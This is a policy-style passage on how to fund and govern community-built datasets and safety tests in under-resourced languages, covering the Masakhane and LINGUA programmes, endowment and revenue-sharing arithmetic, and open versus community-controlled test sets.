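Other funds also support language data. In January 2026 the Masakhane hub asked for proposals to build datasets in 50 African languages, with support from Google's charity, the Gates Foundation and the British and Canadian governments' development programmes, according to HapaKenya's *Masakhane Hub launches landmark funding initiative to scale AI* (2026). Microsoft's *LINGUA Open Call* describes a European programme that chose projects in 16 languages and dialects, including Icelandic, Basque and Maltese, across 10 countries. The programme aims to supply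 data for better European models. Several of those languages are short of data, but the double bind does not fit Iceland well, because it is a rich country.

Marivate wants funders to pay for long-term digital infrastructure rather than short-term methods research or "raw compute". Marivate's work has received gifts from Nvidia, Google's charity, OpenAI and Meta, so the advice on compute runs against the interest of at least one donor, Nvidia, which sells processors. The advice also favours the kind of local institution where Marivate works. Peppin and colleagues want funding for both compute and long-term annotation, which makes sense for a funder that can afford both. When the budget is small and the aim is to test existing models, the evidence supports paying people before paying for compute.

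### Keeping annotators after the grant ends

Most grants end once the dataset is built, while new models keep appearing. Marivate suggests three ways to sustain community-owned data: an endowment like those that fund some open-source software, a share of the revenue when companies use the data, and money from development institutions.

Suppose a coordinator and a few part-time annotators for one language cost $40,000 a year. The options compare roughly as follows, if an endowment can pay out 4% a year and the community receives 30% of sales:

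| Source of money | What it takes to raise $40,000 a year | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Grants | Repeated applications | The team may break up between grants |
| Endowment | $1 million at the start | Few donors will commit that much to one language |
| Revenue sharing | About $133,000 of sales a year | Small languages attract few buyers |
| Development finance | A place in a government or development bank's programme | Priorities can change with the government |

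A $5.5 million endowment would pay for five such teams indefinitely, while the same amount in grants can support 26 projects once. Grants reach more languages and let funders drop work that turns out badly, so they are a reasonable way to start. An endowment makes more sense once a team has shown that it can produce reliable labels, because trained people take the longest to replace.

Revenue sharing suits speech recordings or everyday text better than safety tests. Marivate cites Karya, an Indian organisation that pays its data workers again when it resells their data. A bank that wants a voice assistant in Marathi may buy recordings, but the main customers for harmful prompts are the developers whose models are being tested. A team that depends on those developers for income may hesitate to publish bad scores for their models.

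Development money avoids that conflict and could be much larger. At the New Delhi summit, the UN's Secretary-General called for a $3 billion global fund on AI, The Asia Group reports. One-thousandth of that would endow three language teams. However, the call may not lead to a fund, and a finance ministry may prefer projects with visible economic returns.

### Open data or community control

Selling data requires someone to control access to it. Peppin and colleagues favour open test sets, while Marivate prefers community-governed repositories. In UNDP's Local Language Accelerators, in countries including Mexico, Namibia and Serbia, local language communities and other local partners decide who owns the data and how revenue is shared.

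There is a stronger case for publishing annotation guidelines, lists of harms and testing software than for restricting them, because they reveal little sensitive information. Restricting access makes more sense for the prompts themselves.

The Frontier Model Forum also wants controlled access, but it would have developers and government institutes decide who gets it. A community that wrote the prompts might then have no say over who uses them and might never see the results. Kenya's limited role in the joint government test suggests that this is a real risk.

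A Hausa team could keep control of its test without hiding its methods. It could publish its guidelines and a few dozen sample prompts, keep the rest private, and run the full test itself for anyone who asks. Outsiders could then check how the test works, developers couldn't easily train on the answers, and the team could charge for running it. The team would need a rule, agreed before any payment, that it publishes every score.
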